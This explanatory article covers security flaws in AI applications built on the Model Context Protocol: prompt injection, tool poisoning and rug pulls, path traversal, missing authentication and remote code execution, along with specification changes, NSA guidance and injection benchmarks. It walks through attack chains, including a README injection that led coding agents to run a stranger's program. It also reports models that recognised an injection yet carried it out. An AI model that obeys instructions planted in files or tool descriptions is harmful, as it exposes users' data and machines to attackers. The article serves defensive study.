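# Security flaws in deployed AI systems: prompt injection, remote code execution, improper authentication, path traversal and the Model Context Protocol

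## The Model Context Protocol and the five kinds of flaw

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published it in November 2024. A chat assistant or coding tool that supports MCP can read files, query a database or send email through connectors that other people wrote. Security researchers have reported many flaws in those connectors and in the applications around them. Their reports repeatedly use five labels: prompt injection, remote code execution, improper authentication, path traversal and MCP.

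AI applications need connectors because a language model only takes in text and produces text. Its knowledge ends with its training data, and it can hold only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If a user asks about last night's sales, for example, another program has to fetch the figures and place them in that window. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) explains that without a common standard, every application needs its own integration code for every tool. Ten applications and fifty tools could then require 500 pieces of code. Under a shared protocol, each application and each tool implements the standard once, for a total of 60 implementations. The developers of the Model Context Protocol compare it to a USB-C port.

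The standard fixes the message format (JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for sending requests and replies as structured text), how a connector announces what it can do, and the channels that carry messages. A connector can offer data, ready-made prompts and tools, which are functions that the model can call. Tools carry most of the risk because they can take actions. MCP largely leaves the internal design of the AI application to its developers, and it cannot force an application to ask the user before running a tool. Majeed and colleagues used a language model to classify the code of 1,723 applications on GitHub and found a blocking approval step in only 37.2% of them.

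Use of MCP has grown quickly. On July 28, 2026, the project's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month across the four main software development kits, the libraries programmers use to add MCP support (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a similar figure, over 400 million, and describes it as a fourfold increase within the year. Anthropic's directory then held more than 950 servers, which millions of people used daily. Downloads include automated builds and repeat installations, so they measure developer activity better than the number of people who depend on the software. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that the scanning company Censys had identified more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints by May 2026. Internet scans like these miss servers that run only on a user's own computer.

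### One request, step by step

MCP has three participants. The host is the AI application that the user sees. The server is the program that offers the tools. The client is a component inside the host that handles the connection to one server. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives an example in which the host is the code editor Visual Studio Code. It creates one client for the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another for a server that reads local files.

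Suppose a user named Ana keeps her notes in `/home/ana/projects` and asks Claude's desktop application to summarise `notes.txt`. She has installed the file connector listed in Anthropic's *Filesystem* (2026), which has 14 tools, including ones for reading, writing, moving and searching files.

The host starts this server with a command that can name the folders the server may work in, according to the connector's documentation in Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, a page in a public directory of MCP software. The client then sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a list that gives each tool's name, a description in plain English and a schema for the arguments it accepts. The host gathers the lists from all its servers and makes them available to the model.

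So the model already has the descriptions when it turns to Ana's request. The one for `read_text_file`, which Glama's *Read Text File* reproduces, covers what the tool returns (the complete contents of a single file), how to read only the first or last lines, and a limit: "Only works within allowed directories." The model picks this tool from the 14 and fills in its one required argument, the path. Its output is still only text. The host recognises that text as a tool call, may ask Ana to approve it, and hands it to the client. Without its housekeeping fields, the message from client to server looks like this:

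```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read_text_file",
            "arguments": {"path": "/home/ana/projects/notes.txt"}}}
```

The server checks that the path lies inside an allowed folder, opens the file and sends back its contents. The host adds the contents to the conversation, and the model reads them and writes the summary.

By then the model's context holds Ana's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of the file, all as text. Padilla traces several classes of vulnerability to the way a model reads descriptions and retrieved data as trusted context and then writes the arguments for its next tool call. "Trusted" is a little strong, since hosts can mark which text came from a tool and developers train models to treat it with caution. But the model still has to infer from the wording which text to act on, and it can get this wrong.

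Nobody attacked Ana in this example, but outsiders could have done so in several ways. The server's developer wrote the tool descriptions and can change them later; Anthropic warns users of its directory that it cannot verify that tools will stay the same. Someone else may have written part of `notes.txt`, or Ana may have pasted it from a web page. The model would read any hostile instructions in the tool descriptions or the file. The server is also at risk, because the model composed the path, perhaps influenced by something it had just read, so the server has to treat the path as untrusted input.

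An attack can happen even before the host and server exchange their first message. A host starts a local server by running a command from a configuration file, and an attacker may have supplied that file. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the example of a command that launches a package and also uploads the user's private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines.

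Unknown callers are a separate problem. Ana's server takes messages only from the host that started it. If she put it on the internet, anyone could send it a `tools/call` message without using a model. Such an MCP server is a web API, a program that answers requests over the web. It accepts requests from any client that can send them, according to *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training page from PortSwigger, which makes security-testing software.

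### Local and remote servers

The damage any of this can do depends on whose permissions the server has. A local server runs on the user's machine. The host launches it and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (stdio). The server runs under the user's identity, so it can open any file that Ana can. It also inherits the host's environment, which can include passwords and access keys. A check in the server's own code restricts it to `/home/ana/projects`. Unless the host runs the server in a sandbox, the operating system does not enforce that restriction, so a mistake in the check can expose the rest of Ana's files.

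Communication over stdio keeps strangers from calling the server directly. Some local servers instead use HTTP and listen for requests on the user's machine. A malicious web page can sometimes reach these servers through DNS rebinding, in which the attacker switches their domain name to point to the visitor's own computer.

A remote server runs on somebody else's machine and takes requests over the network. It has the permissions of the account its operator runs it under, including access to any databases and internal systems that account can reach, and often has permissions from its users as well. For example, Ana might link such a server to her company's cloud storage through OAuth, a standard for granting limited access to an account without sharing a password. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*,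 therefore treat authentication as the security boundary between an attacker's client and the accounts that users have linked. One flaw in a remote server may expose the operator's systems and every linked account, whereas a flaw in a local server mostly endangers the person who installed it.

### Five labels of different kinds

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains standard catalogues of software flaws. Its *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* distinguishes three things that descriptions of vulnerabilities often mix up. A weakness is the underlying defect, such as "missing authentication". A prerequisite is something about the attacker or the situation, such as "unauthenticated remote attacker". A technical impact is what the attacker achieves, such as "execute malicious code". The five labels in reports on MCP span these categories, so a single incident can have several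 of them.

In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result, as it would in Ana's notes. Researchers call it tool poisoning when the text is in a tool's name or description. Injection does no harm by itself, so the harm depends on which tools the model can call next and on what the host allows.

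Path traversal is a coding defect in which a program that should stay within one folder accepts a file path from outside and fails to handle elements such as `..`, which stands for "one folder up". GCVE's *Improper Limitation of a Pathname to a Restricted Directory*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, defines it in essentially this way. A common mistake is to check only how the path begins. The path `/home/ana/projects/../.ssh/id_rsa` begins with the permitted folder, `/home/ana/projects`, but the computer resolves it to `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa`, a private key outside that folder. A sound check resolves the path, including any links, before comparing it with the permitted folder.

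MITRE defines improper authentication as a failure to prove, or to prove sufficiently, that someone who claims an identity really has it. Sometimes there is no check at all. Zhou and colleagues found no authentication on 40.55% of the 7,973 live remote servers they identified. A faulty check can be harder to notice. Some servers have accepted a session ID, an identifier for an ongoing exchange, as proof of who is calling, so anyone who learns or guesses the ID can pose as the user. The July 2026 version of MCP has no protocol-level sessions, but a server can still make the same mistake with its own identifiers. Authorization, by contrast, governs what a caller may do once its identity is established. A server that hides an administrator's tool from ordinary users but still runs it when they call it has an authorization flaw.

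In remote code execution, an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. Many defects can lead to this outcome. One is command injection, in which a program builds a command out of text that was meant to be data. The *Security Best Practices* describe a case where a malicious server supplies a web address for a login page and the client opens it by passing it to the system's command shell, which runs part of the address as a further command. Some servers deliberately offer a tool for running commands, and an attacker who can control what that tool runs needs no such defect. The specification of the Model Context Protocol treats tools in general as "arbitrary code execution".

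The MCP label identifies where a flaw is (in a server, a client, a host or a shared library) rather than what went wrong, and the other four kinds of flaw can all occur there. Researchers differ on how much of this is new. PortSwigger holds that MCP servers are subject to the same vulnerabilities as any other web API, but adds that some are specific to the protocol. Padilla sees several attacks as native to MCP, including path traversal through the "cursor", the value a client sends to request the next page of a long list. The cursor attack looks like ordinary path traversal through a new parameter. Padilla's case is stronger for tool poisoning, because an ordinary web API does not normally have a caller that reads its documentation and may obey instructions in it.

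Three of these flaws can combine in a single attack. Suppose that Ana switches to a different file server, one that checks only whether a path begins with `/home/ana/projects`. She asks the model to summarize a document written by a stranger. The document contains a buried instruction to save a "formatting template" to `/home/ana/projects/../.bashrc`, and the model follows it by calling the server's writing tool (prompt injection). The path passes the check, but the `..` moves the write up into Ana's home folder (path traversal). On many systems `.bashrc` is a script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal, so the stranger's commands run on Ana's machine the next time she opens one (remote code execution).

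Suppose Ana's employer puts the same server on the internet and does not check who is calling. The stranger can then skip the document and the model and send the write request directly, this time to plant commands on the employer's machine. The stranger gets in through improper authentication instead of prompt injection, but the defect and the outcome are the same. A correct path check would stop both attacks from writing outside the permitted folder. It would not stop a model manipulated by prompt injection from overwriting Ana's notes inside that folder, because the tool is allowed to write there.

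### CVE, CWE and CVSS

Public vulnerability records use three abbreviations. A CVE number identifies one disclosed vulnerability in a particular product. A CWE number identifies a type of weakness, from a catalogue of more than 900; path traversal is CWE-22 and improper authentication is CWE-287. CVSS scores rate severity from 0 to 10. Secmons' *CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration)*, a page on a small security site, lists CVE-2026-2441 as CWE-416 (the use of memory that a program has already released), with a CVSS score of 8.8, or "High".

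The score reflects how an attacker reaches the target, whether the attacker first needs privileges or some action by the victim, and the effect on the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, according to Vulcan Cyber's *Mapping CVEs to MITRE*. It does not measure how many people run the software, and a high base score does not mean that anyone has attacked it.

These catalogues fit some of the five labels better than others. Remote code execution has no CWE number of its own because it is the result of a flaw, and MCP has none because it is a setting in which flaws occur. Anyone counting cases of remote code execution has to either read the descriptions or count weaknesses that often lead to it, such as command injection, and the two totals will differ. Even where a suitable number exists, the record may list the wrong one. MITRE acknowledges in guidance last updated in March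 2024 that the people who handle vulnerability records do not yet match them to root causes accurately at scale.

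## What the protocol's design requires and leaves open

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification is public, so anyone can check some claims about MCP's security against it. Capitalised words show how strict each rule is: MUST marks an obligation, SHOULD a recommendation that developers may set aside with good reason, and MAY or OPTIONAL a free choice. Published descriptions of MCP sometimes get these levels wrong. The rules have also changed considerably since 2024. Each version is identified by its date, and Anthropic counts the July 28, 2026 version as the fifth.

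### Authentication rules from 2024 to 2026

Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, researchers at the network company Akamai, write in *The New MCP Specification* that MCP began as a local tool for single users. That may explain why the first version of the Model Context Protocol (2024), 2024-11-05, had no authentication rules. The maintainers wrote that they were considering ways to add some. Until then, clients and servers could agree on their own schemes.

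According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2025), version 2025-03-26 added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1. Suppose Ana connects her desktop application to a remote server that manages her company's cloud storage. The client's first request carries no credentials, so the server returns error 401, "Unauthorized". The client then opens Ana's browser at an authorization server, a program that checks her identity and prompts her to choose what to allow. Once she agrees, the browser passes a short code to the client, which exchanges it for an access token and attaches that token to every later request.

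The March 2025 rules already required clients to protect the code with a technique called PKCE. The client generates a secret, sends a scrambled form of it at the start, and reveals the secret only when it redeems the code, so an attacker who intercepts just the code cannot use it.

The token was still a weak point, because it works for whoever holds it. If Ana also connects to a malicious server, her client might give that server a token that the storage server would accept too. Version 2025-06-18 made clients name the server for which they want a token, which the changelog says is meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). That version also requires a server to reject tokens that were not issued for it and forbids it from forwarding a client's token to another service (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The binding between token and server works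 only if the authorization server supports it.

Version 2025-11-25 of the Model Context Protocol dealt mostly with how a client identifies itself to an authorization server. Earlier, the specification had recommended Dynamic Client Registration, which lets any client register with the server automatically. The new version recommended identifying a client by a web address where its developer publishes the client's details, and kept automatic registration for compatibility. It also required clients to refuse to continue if an authorization server did not advertise support for PKCE.

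The July 2026 version addresses the mix-up attack, in which an attacker who runs one authorization server tries to make a client send it a code that an honest authorization server issued. In their post on the release candidate, the maintainers write that this class of attack is more common in MCP because one client deals with many servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The client must now record which authorization server it is using before it opens the browser, and compare that record with a value called `iss` in the reply. But *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes sending `iss` only a SHOULD for authorization servers. If the honest server omits it, the client may have nothing to compare and will carry on, so the attack can still work. The maintainers expect to make the value mandatory in a later version.

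### What is optional and what is required

Every version of the specification since March 2025 has contained the sentence "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations." A developer can therefore follow the authorization rules and still put a server on the internet that accepts calls from anyone. In the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page requires servers to "implement proper access controls" but does not define "proper". The page also gives separate advice for unauthenticated servers, so the protocol evidently allows them. Open access may well be proper for a server that publishes weather forecasts.

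Under the November 2025 overview of the Model Context Protocol (2025), developers who want authorization on a remote server SHOULD use the OAuth framework, though a client and server can agree on a custom scheme. Local servers SHOULD NOT use the framework and should take credentials from their environment instead.

The strict rules apply only to developers who adopt the framework. Their clients MUST use PKCE and name the target server, and their servers MUST check every token. Zavodchik and colleagues write that the July version "forces a move to strict OAuth 2.1 requirements", but this is true only for these developers.

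### Duties left to hosts and servers

The protocol carries messages between programs but does not inspect what the programs do with them. The *Tools* page therefore assigns most protective work to the developers at each end:

| Duty | Who has it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Validate all tool inputs | Server | MUST |
| Limit how often callers run tools | Server | MUST |
| Sanitize tool outputs | Server | MUST |
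| Distrust a tool's annotations (such as "read-only") unless the server is trusted | Client | MUST |
| Keep a person able to refuse tool calls | Host | SHOULD |
| Ask the user before sensitive operations | Client | SHOULD |
| Show the user a tool's inputs before sending them | Client | SHOULD |
| Tell apart tools with the same name on different servers | Client | SHOULD |

The obligations on servers are broad. "Validate all tool inputs" does not specify how to check a file path, so a developer whose server checks only the start of the path may believe that it complies. These obligations also do not protect against a malicious server, whose author will ignore them. Ana then depends on her host and client, and the protocol only recommends that they ask for consent. Majeed and colleagues found that most applications lacked a blocking approval step. One might expect this when consent is only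 recommended, but the finding does not prove that the wording was the cause.

Limits on a tool's reach also depend heavily on the server's developer. In OAuth, a client requests scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. If the server does not specify which scope a request needs, the client requests every scope the server lists. Under the specification, that list is meant to be minimal, but if the developer lists every scope, the client will request them all.

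MCP specifies even less about logging. The July version deprecates the feature for sending log messages from server to client, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The suggested replacements are a local server's error output and OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software. Neither requires a server to record who ran which tool.

### The NSA's guidance of May 2026

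The US National Security Agency reviewed MCP while the November 2025 version was current. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) lists eight areas of weakness, including access control, token and session security, and approval workflows. The agency writes that the protocol does not tie a session to an identity, and that many implementations omit authentication or do not distinguish users who may read data from users who may delete it. It warns that an attacker could reuse a stolen token or take over a session, and that a server the user has already approved could gain new capabilities without triggering another review. It cites a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation, replaced it after the second use, and got the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages.

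The agency lists serialization, the packing of structured data into messages, because the packed text can contain instructions or code that the receiving program acts on. It also lists missing audit logs and denial of service, in which an attacker exhausts a server with complex or recursive tasks. Another category, inconsistent behaviour, covers agents that interpret the same request differently depending on what they read earlier. An attacker can exploit this by preparing what the agent reads first. The last category is misconfiguration, such as a weather server that someone later connects to sensitive data without adding restrictions.

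The agency makes nine recommendations:

- Choose maintained MCP projects, since the protocol's own documentation lists many popular servers as archived.
- Separate tools that handle public data from those that handle sensitive data, and filter outgoing connections.
- Check every parameter against a schema, an expected range and the context in which the tool will use it.
- Run tools in operating-system sandboxes with the fewest permissions that will do.
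- Sign messages and give them expiry times.
- Treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step.
- Log every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved.
- Keep an inventory of MCP software and patch it.
- Scan internal networks for unauthenticated or unapproved servers.

Sandboxing Ana's file connector, as advised, would limit the damage from a mistake in its path check. Signatures would help less, because they verify that a message came from a particular client and was not altered. When a hidden instruction in a document misleads the model, the resulting tool call still comes from the genuine client and carries a valid signature.

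The agency writes that the core specification sets no requirements for managing the life of tokens, but the November 2025 version does. It requires authorization servers to rotate the refresh tokens they issue to public clients. Refresh tokens let a client obtain new access tokens, and public clients are applications that cannot keep a secret of their own. MCP servers must also reject expired tokens. The agency has a point about access tokens, since the specification only recommends short lifetimes for them.

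The guidance gives no figures, so "many implementations omit authentication entirely" could describe a tenth of servers or most of them. Its examples, a mix of researchers' demonstrations and disclosed flaws, show that an attack is possible.

### The July 2026 revision

In the earlier versions, a client connecting over HTTP began with a handshake. The server could reply with a session ID, which the client sent with each later request. This tied the client to one copy of the server unless all copies shared a store of sessions. The July version removes the handshake and the protocol's sessions. Each request now carries the protocol version and client details, so any copy of the server can answer it. The maintainers made the change mainly to help servers scale, since an operator can now put many copies behind an ordinary load balancer, a program that spreads requests among machines.

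The protocol no longer has session IDs for attackers to steal. Servers can also no longer send users unsolicited prompts, because they may ask for input only while handling a request from the client. The maintainers dropped a command for listing background tasks because, without sessions, they saw no safe way to show callers only their own tasks.

But many applications still need to remember things between requests. A shopping server, for example, can create a basket and return an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model passes back whenever it adds an item. Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, points out that this identifier, or handle, is now part of the conversation, whereas the old session ID travelled in a header that the model never saw. Someone may paste the conversation into a support ticket, or a malicious tool result may give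 the model an attacker's handle to use. Pik, a product manager at the security company Backslash, writes that whoever has the string can gain access, but this is true only if the server doesn't check who is presenting it. The *Tools* page advises servers to make that check on every call, but marks the advice as non-normative, so it is not a formal requirement.

A related risk arises when a server pauses a task to ask the user something. The server can store its progress in a field called `requestState`, which the client sends back with the user's answer. In the maintainers' example, the server asks for confirmation before deleting three files. The field is encoded in base64, which anyone can decode, and it contains a step number and the file names `a`, `b` and `c`. A caller could replace `c` with another name, and a server that accepted the returned text without checking it would delete the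 wrong file.

Tampering with a request helps a user mainly when it changes a field she is not entitled to set, such as one that records a customer's account or a manager's approval. A server can detect tampering by attaching a cryptographic code that only it can compute and checking that code when the data returns. Zavodchik and colleagues note that the specification warns developers to verify this data but prescribes no method.

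The three researchers raise a similar concern about `_meta`, the object that now carries the client's details in each request. An attacker can add fields to it, such as `"authenticated": true`, and a server that relied on them would grant access it should refuse. The danger is real but familiar, since every other part of a request also comes from the caller. They do not name a server that makes this mistake.

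A request's headers can also disagree with its body. Each HTTP request must now repeat the method and the tool's name in its headers, so that a gateway, a program that filters traffic in front of the server, can make decisions without reading the body. An attacker might write `tools/list` in the header, which the gateway allows, and put a `tools/call` in the body. The specification requires a server that processes the body to reject a mismatch with an HTTP 400 error, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* accepts this defence but still advises gateways to read the body before they allow a sensitive operation. That seems sound, because otherwise the gateway's protection depends on a check in somebody else's server. Developers can also mark tool arguments to be copied into headers, where every intermediary could see a password or access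 key and might log it. The specification recommends against marking sensitive arguments in this way.

MCP Apps, an official extension, lets servers supply interactive panels for the host to display. If a panel shows text that an outsider submitted without neutralizing any script in it, the script runs when the next user opens the panel. The host must confine panels to a sandboxed frame, which keeps the script away from the rest of the application. Actions that start in a panel also go through the same consent process as other tool calls. Neither measure stops a panel from imitating the host's login window and collecting the user's password. Pik considers this especially dangerous in code editors, where developers expect login prompts.

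Pik's criticism of another change is weaker. Roots, a feature through which a client gives a server a list of folders, is now deprecated, but according to the changelog it will remain fully functional for at least twelve months. Pik writes that Roots "no longer exists" and that the protocol has lost its one structural barrier around files, but Roots was a weak barrier because it relied on the server's own code to follow the list. Pik's main example, in which an agent opened 340 unrelated files while preparing a usage report, happened before the revision.

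Zavodchik and colleagues also warn that a caller can start a resource-intensive background task with one lightweight request and then disconnect. They and Pik wrote before the final release, and both their employers sell products that address the risks they describe. They identify mistakes a careless developer could make under the new rules, but report no attacks that exploited the new features.

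### Protocol or implementation

Critics disagree about whether to blame the protocol or the people who build on it. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) puts much of the responsibility on the specification. It argues that the protocol's designers made constraints on behaviour optional to suit many kinds of AI agent, and that this led to software development kits that are easy to misuse. Thousands of servers may depend on the same kit, so a protection the kit lacks can be missing from all of them. The NSA likewise calls the original design "flexible and underspecified".

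Most of the flaws are arguably familiar programming mistakes repeated in new software. The NSA itself gives the example of MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers, which accepted unverified input that let attackers run code. The agency presents the case as a well-known weakness that returned because developers neglected basic precautions. A protocol for passing messages cannot check how a program opens a file after a message arrives.

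One way to test the two positions is to ask whether software that obeyed every MUST could still have the flaw. Path traversal and command injection are mostly implementation errors, because the server has broken the rule to validate its inputs, even if that rule could be more specific. A remote server with no authentication, however, can obey every MUST. The operator chose to expose it, but the specification permits that choice. The answer can also depend on the version of the specification. A server that accepts tokens meant for another service breaks an explicit MCP rule today, but the March 2025 version had no such rule.

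MCP's design is partly responsible for what happens after a prompt injection succeeds, but less so for the injection itself. A client can meet every mandatory requirement and still pass a poisoned tool description to the model, because the model needs the description to choose a tool. Any protocol that gave a model descriptions written by strangers would have the same problem. MCP's designers could have reduced the damage by requiring approval for sensitive calls, and by requiring it again whenever a description changes. They only recommended the first, and the NSA found that changes to an approved server often need no further consent.

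Compulsory authentication would burden servers that publish harmless public data, and a server that ignored the requirement could still exchange messages with clients that do not check for compliance. The maintainers now require a matching test in their conformance suite before a change to the standard becomes final, and they use the suite to score the official development kits. This should catch some errors in the kits, but it does not test the servers that other people build with them.

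The specification can't show how often things go wrong, because it doesn't show how many developers follow each rule. Nearly all developers or hardly any might follow an optional rule, and many might ignore a mandatory one. If Yang and colleagues are right about the effect of optional clauses, developers should skip optional protections more often than mandatory ones. Testing this requires counting how many real servers and clients lack each kind of protection.

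## Controlled experiments on prompt injection through tools

Researchers measure prompt injection by experiment. They give a model some tools, plant hostile text where the model will read it, and record how often the attacker succeeds. Reading a server's code shows whether it checks passwords or file paths, but vulnerability to prompt injection is harder to assess this way because it depends on how a model reacts to a piece of text. A model that ignores one wording may follow another.

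### Why injected text works

Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, a benchmark of attacks on MCP systems, write down what a model has in front of it at turn *t* of a conversation:

```
c_t = (h, p, S_t, R_≤t)
```

Here `h` is the host's fixed instructions, `p` is the user's task, `S_t` is the set of tool descriptions and argument schemas, and `R_≤t` is everything the tools have returned so far. The model chooses its next action based on this context. In Ana's case, `p` is her request for a summary and `R_≤t` contains the text of `notes.txt`.

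The four parts deserve very different amounts of trust, but they reach the model as one sequence of text. With a database, a programmer can send a query containing a placeholder and supply the user's text separately, and the database will treat that text as data even if it looks like a command. Language models have no such guarantee. Even when a host marks where a tool result begins, the model's next action depends on all the text, so a sentence in `notes.txt` phrased as an instruction can change that action.

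### Four entry points

An attacker can put text into this context in four places. The first is the user's message, either because the attacker is the user (as with a public chatbot) or because the user pasted in hostile text. The second is a document that the model fetches, such as Ana's notes. Documents usually arrive inside tool results, but the attacker may have written only the document and have no control over the server. The third is a tool result written entirely by a malicious server, such as a fake error message containing instructions for the model. The fourth is the tool description, which is in the context before the user types anything.

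Birhan and colleagues tested nine models on all four types of attack. On average, attacks in the user's message succeeded in 37.8% of trials, attacks in files in 53.3%, and attacks in tool responses in 61.5%. Poisoned descriptions requiring unnecessary tool calls succeeded in 51.9%.

The averages combine very different results from individual models. The attacks in messages and files never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas the file attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 in all 15 trials. But poisoned tool descriptions led the two Claude models to make extra calls in 40% and 60% of trials. A model that resists attacks in messages and files may therefore still follow instructions in a poisoned tool description. Each figure comes from five scenarios run three times each, so small differences between models mean little.

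Attacks written for one place also do not transfer well to another. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark discussed below, moved attacks written for tool results into tool descriptions, where they lost most of their effect. The paper suggests this is because a tool result is the most recent text in the context, so the model treats it almost like a new request, while a description comes earlier and has to influence a later decision.

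### Poisoned and changing descriptions

Suppose Ana installs a weather connector whose description explains how to get a forecast but also includes an instruction to first read a private file and send its contents somewhere. Ana may never see the description, but the model receives it with every request. The model can follow the instruction using the file connector Ana already trusts, so the weather tool never needs to run. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports that the security company Invariant Labs disclosed this attack, called tool poisoning, in April 2025 and showed that it could make Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor leak data.

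Reading the description at installation would help Ana only until the server's developer changed it. Researchers call such a change a "rug pull", and the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA cited was one. A host could detect the change by storing a hash, a short fingerprint of the description, when the user approves a tool and comparing it with a new hash at each connection. Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, read the code of eleven popular frameworks for building AI agents. None of the frameworks made this comparison or checked descriptions for suspicious content.

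The two researchers sent five reports of such problems to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of an MCP development kit replied that the host should protect against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, which makes the most downloaded of the frameworks, answered that its library should pass on information exactly as the server supplies it. Microsoft and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, said that their users are expected to connect only to servers they trust.

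Each reply is reasonable on its own. A library that rewrote descriptions might break legitimate tools, and no library can determine whom its users should trust. But the first reply relies on hosts, and most of the applications that Majeed and colleagues examined run tools without waiting for approval.

### A demonstration on two coding agents

*The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026), a July 2026 post by a pseudonymous researcher, demonstrates prompt injection in deployed products. The first target was Anthropic's coding agent running the model Claude Fable 5. A week later, veganmosfet updated the post to add OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol.

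The user only asked the agent to summarise a code repository that contained a short README file and nothing else. The agent opened the file, and the hostile text reached it through the results of its own tool calls. It then began to work through a series of challenges unrelated to the summary. Eventually it downloaded a program from the internet and ran it without properly inspecting it, which gave the attacker remote code execution on the user's machine.

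This was harmful because the agent could run commands, download files and act without asking first, a setting called "YOLO mode". It could not have downloaded the program without a network connection. If the agent had needed approval, a user waiting for a summary would have seen a request to run an unknown program and might have refused it.

The attack did not always work. In two of the ten runs with Fable 5, the agent looked at the program more carefully and refused to run it, and four runs triggered Anthropic's safety classifiers. veganmosfet thought Fable 5 was probably more robust than the earlier Opus 4.8. Ten runs of a hand-built attack can't give a reliable success rate, but they show that a strong model with a well-known coding tool can end up running a stranger's code when asked only for a summary.

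### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Benchmarks test many attacks on many models under the same conditions. Those from 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. *MCPTox* used tools from more than 45 real MCP servers and found an average attack success rate of 36.5%. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) compared types of attack, and the most effective type succeeded 76.5% of the time on average. It worked through the parameters that a tool requested from the model and contained no explicit malicious instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would find little to flag.

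*When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) reports a benchmark of older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers wrote 32 poisoned descriptions, ran each five times per model in a sandbox, and then looked for traces such as a new file or a server log entry. GPT-4o carried out the attack in 99.7% of runs. The models usually finished the user's task as well, so the user would have had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

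| Benchmark | Models | Attacks | Success rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MCPTox*, August 2025 | 20 agents | Built on 45+ real servers | 36.5% on average | The model produced the attacker's tool call |
| Liu and colleagues, May 2026 | 8 | 32 cases, 5 runs each | 72.3% to 99.7% | Traces in the sandbox |
| Birhan and colleagues, October 2026 | 9 | 125 scenarios, 3 runs each | 44.3% to 81.6% | Logged events, or a judgement by another model |
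| Shaikh and Montaruli, November 2026 | 18 | 45 scenarios in 12 set-ups | 0.4% to 49.7% | A dispatched call or contact with the attacker's server |

The rates in the table measure different things. Birhan and colleagues deliberately included attacks that the model never sees, such as one that redirects the network connection to another server. That attack succeeded every time against every model because the models had nothing to refuse. Their average of 64.4% therefore describes whole systems more than it describes models.

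Shaikh and Montaruli came closest to isolating tool poisoning. They connected each model to two local servers, a legitimate one with five tools for files and web requests and a malicious one with a poisoned description or reply. They planted a secret in a folder and set up a separate "canary" server that stood in for the attacker's machine and logged every request. They then gave the model an ordinary task. The 18 models, 45 scenarios and 12 set-ups (the eleven frameworks and OpenAI's plain programming interface) made 9,720 combinations.

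Of the 9,215 combinations that produced a verdict, 2,113 (22.9%) counted as vulnerable. The secret itself reached the canary server in only 255 of these (2.8% of all verdicts). That lower figure probably understates the danger. In 1,067 of the vulnerable cases, the model called a tool on the malicious server that the researchers had programmed to log the call and send nothing further. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained.

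The choice of framework made little difference. Nine of the twelve set-ups fell between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the three exceptions had mechanical causes. Pydantic AI had a rate of only 16.6% because it does not allow two tools to be registered with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios before the model received any input. AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the model requested. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as program code, had the highest rate, 34.4%.

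Differences between models were much larger. Amazon Nova Pro was vulnerable in 49.7% of its cases and Claude Fable 5 in 0.4%, or 2 of 465. Liu and colleagues had proposed a "paradox of capability", in which models that follow instructions better are easier to misuse. *COPEX* offers some support for this among small models, two of which never made the extra calls that a poisoned description called for, perhaps because they could not. But the newest Claude models in the November test were more capable than their predecessors and about ten times less vulnerable. At Mistral, a French developer, the newer and larger model was more vulnerable. Capability alone does not predict resistance, and what each developer trained for probably matters more.

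*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompt injection with and without MCP on three older models and 847 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 53.7% of cases through MCP and in 26.4% when the same kinds of tools were connected in other ways. The gap was widest, 61.3% against 19.7%, for attacks that spread from one server to another. This supports critics who blame the protocol's design, since MCP encourages users to connect many servers to one model. However, the result applies to the implementations tested, and new tests are needed to know whether MCP also doubles the success rate on current models.

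### Rates for recent models

In late July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested Fable 5 and three other models. The failure rates for the other three were 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 12.4% for GPT-5.5. In four of Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the tool call the attacker wanted, so a warning in a model's output does not prove that the model will refuse.

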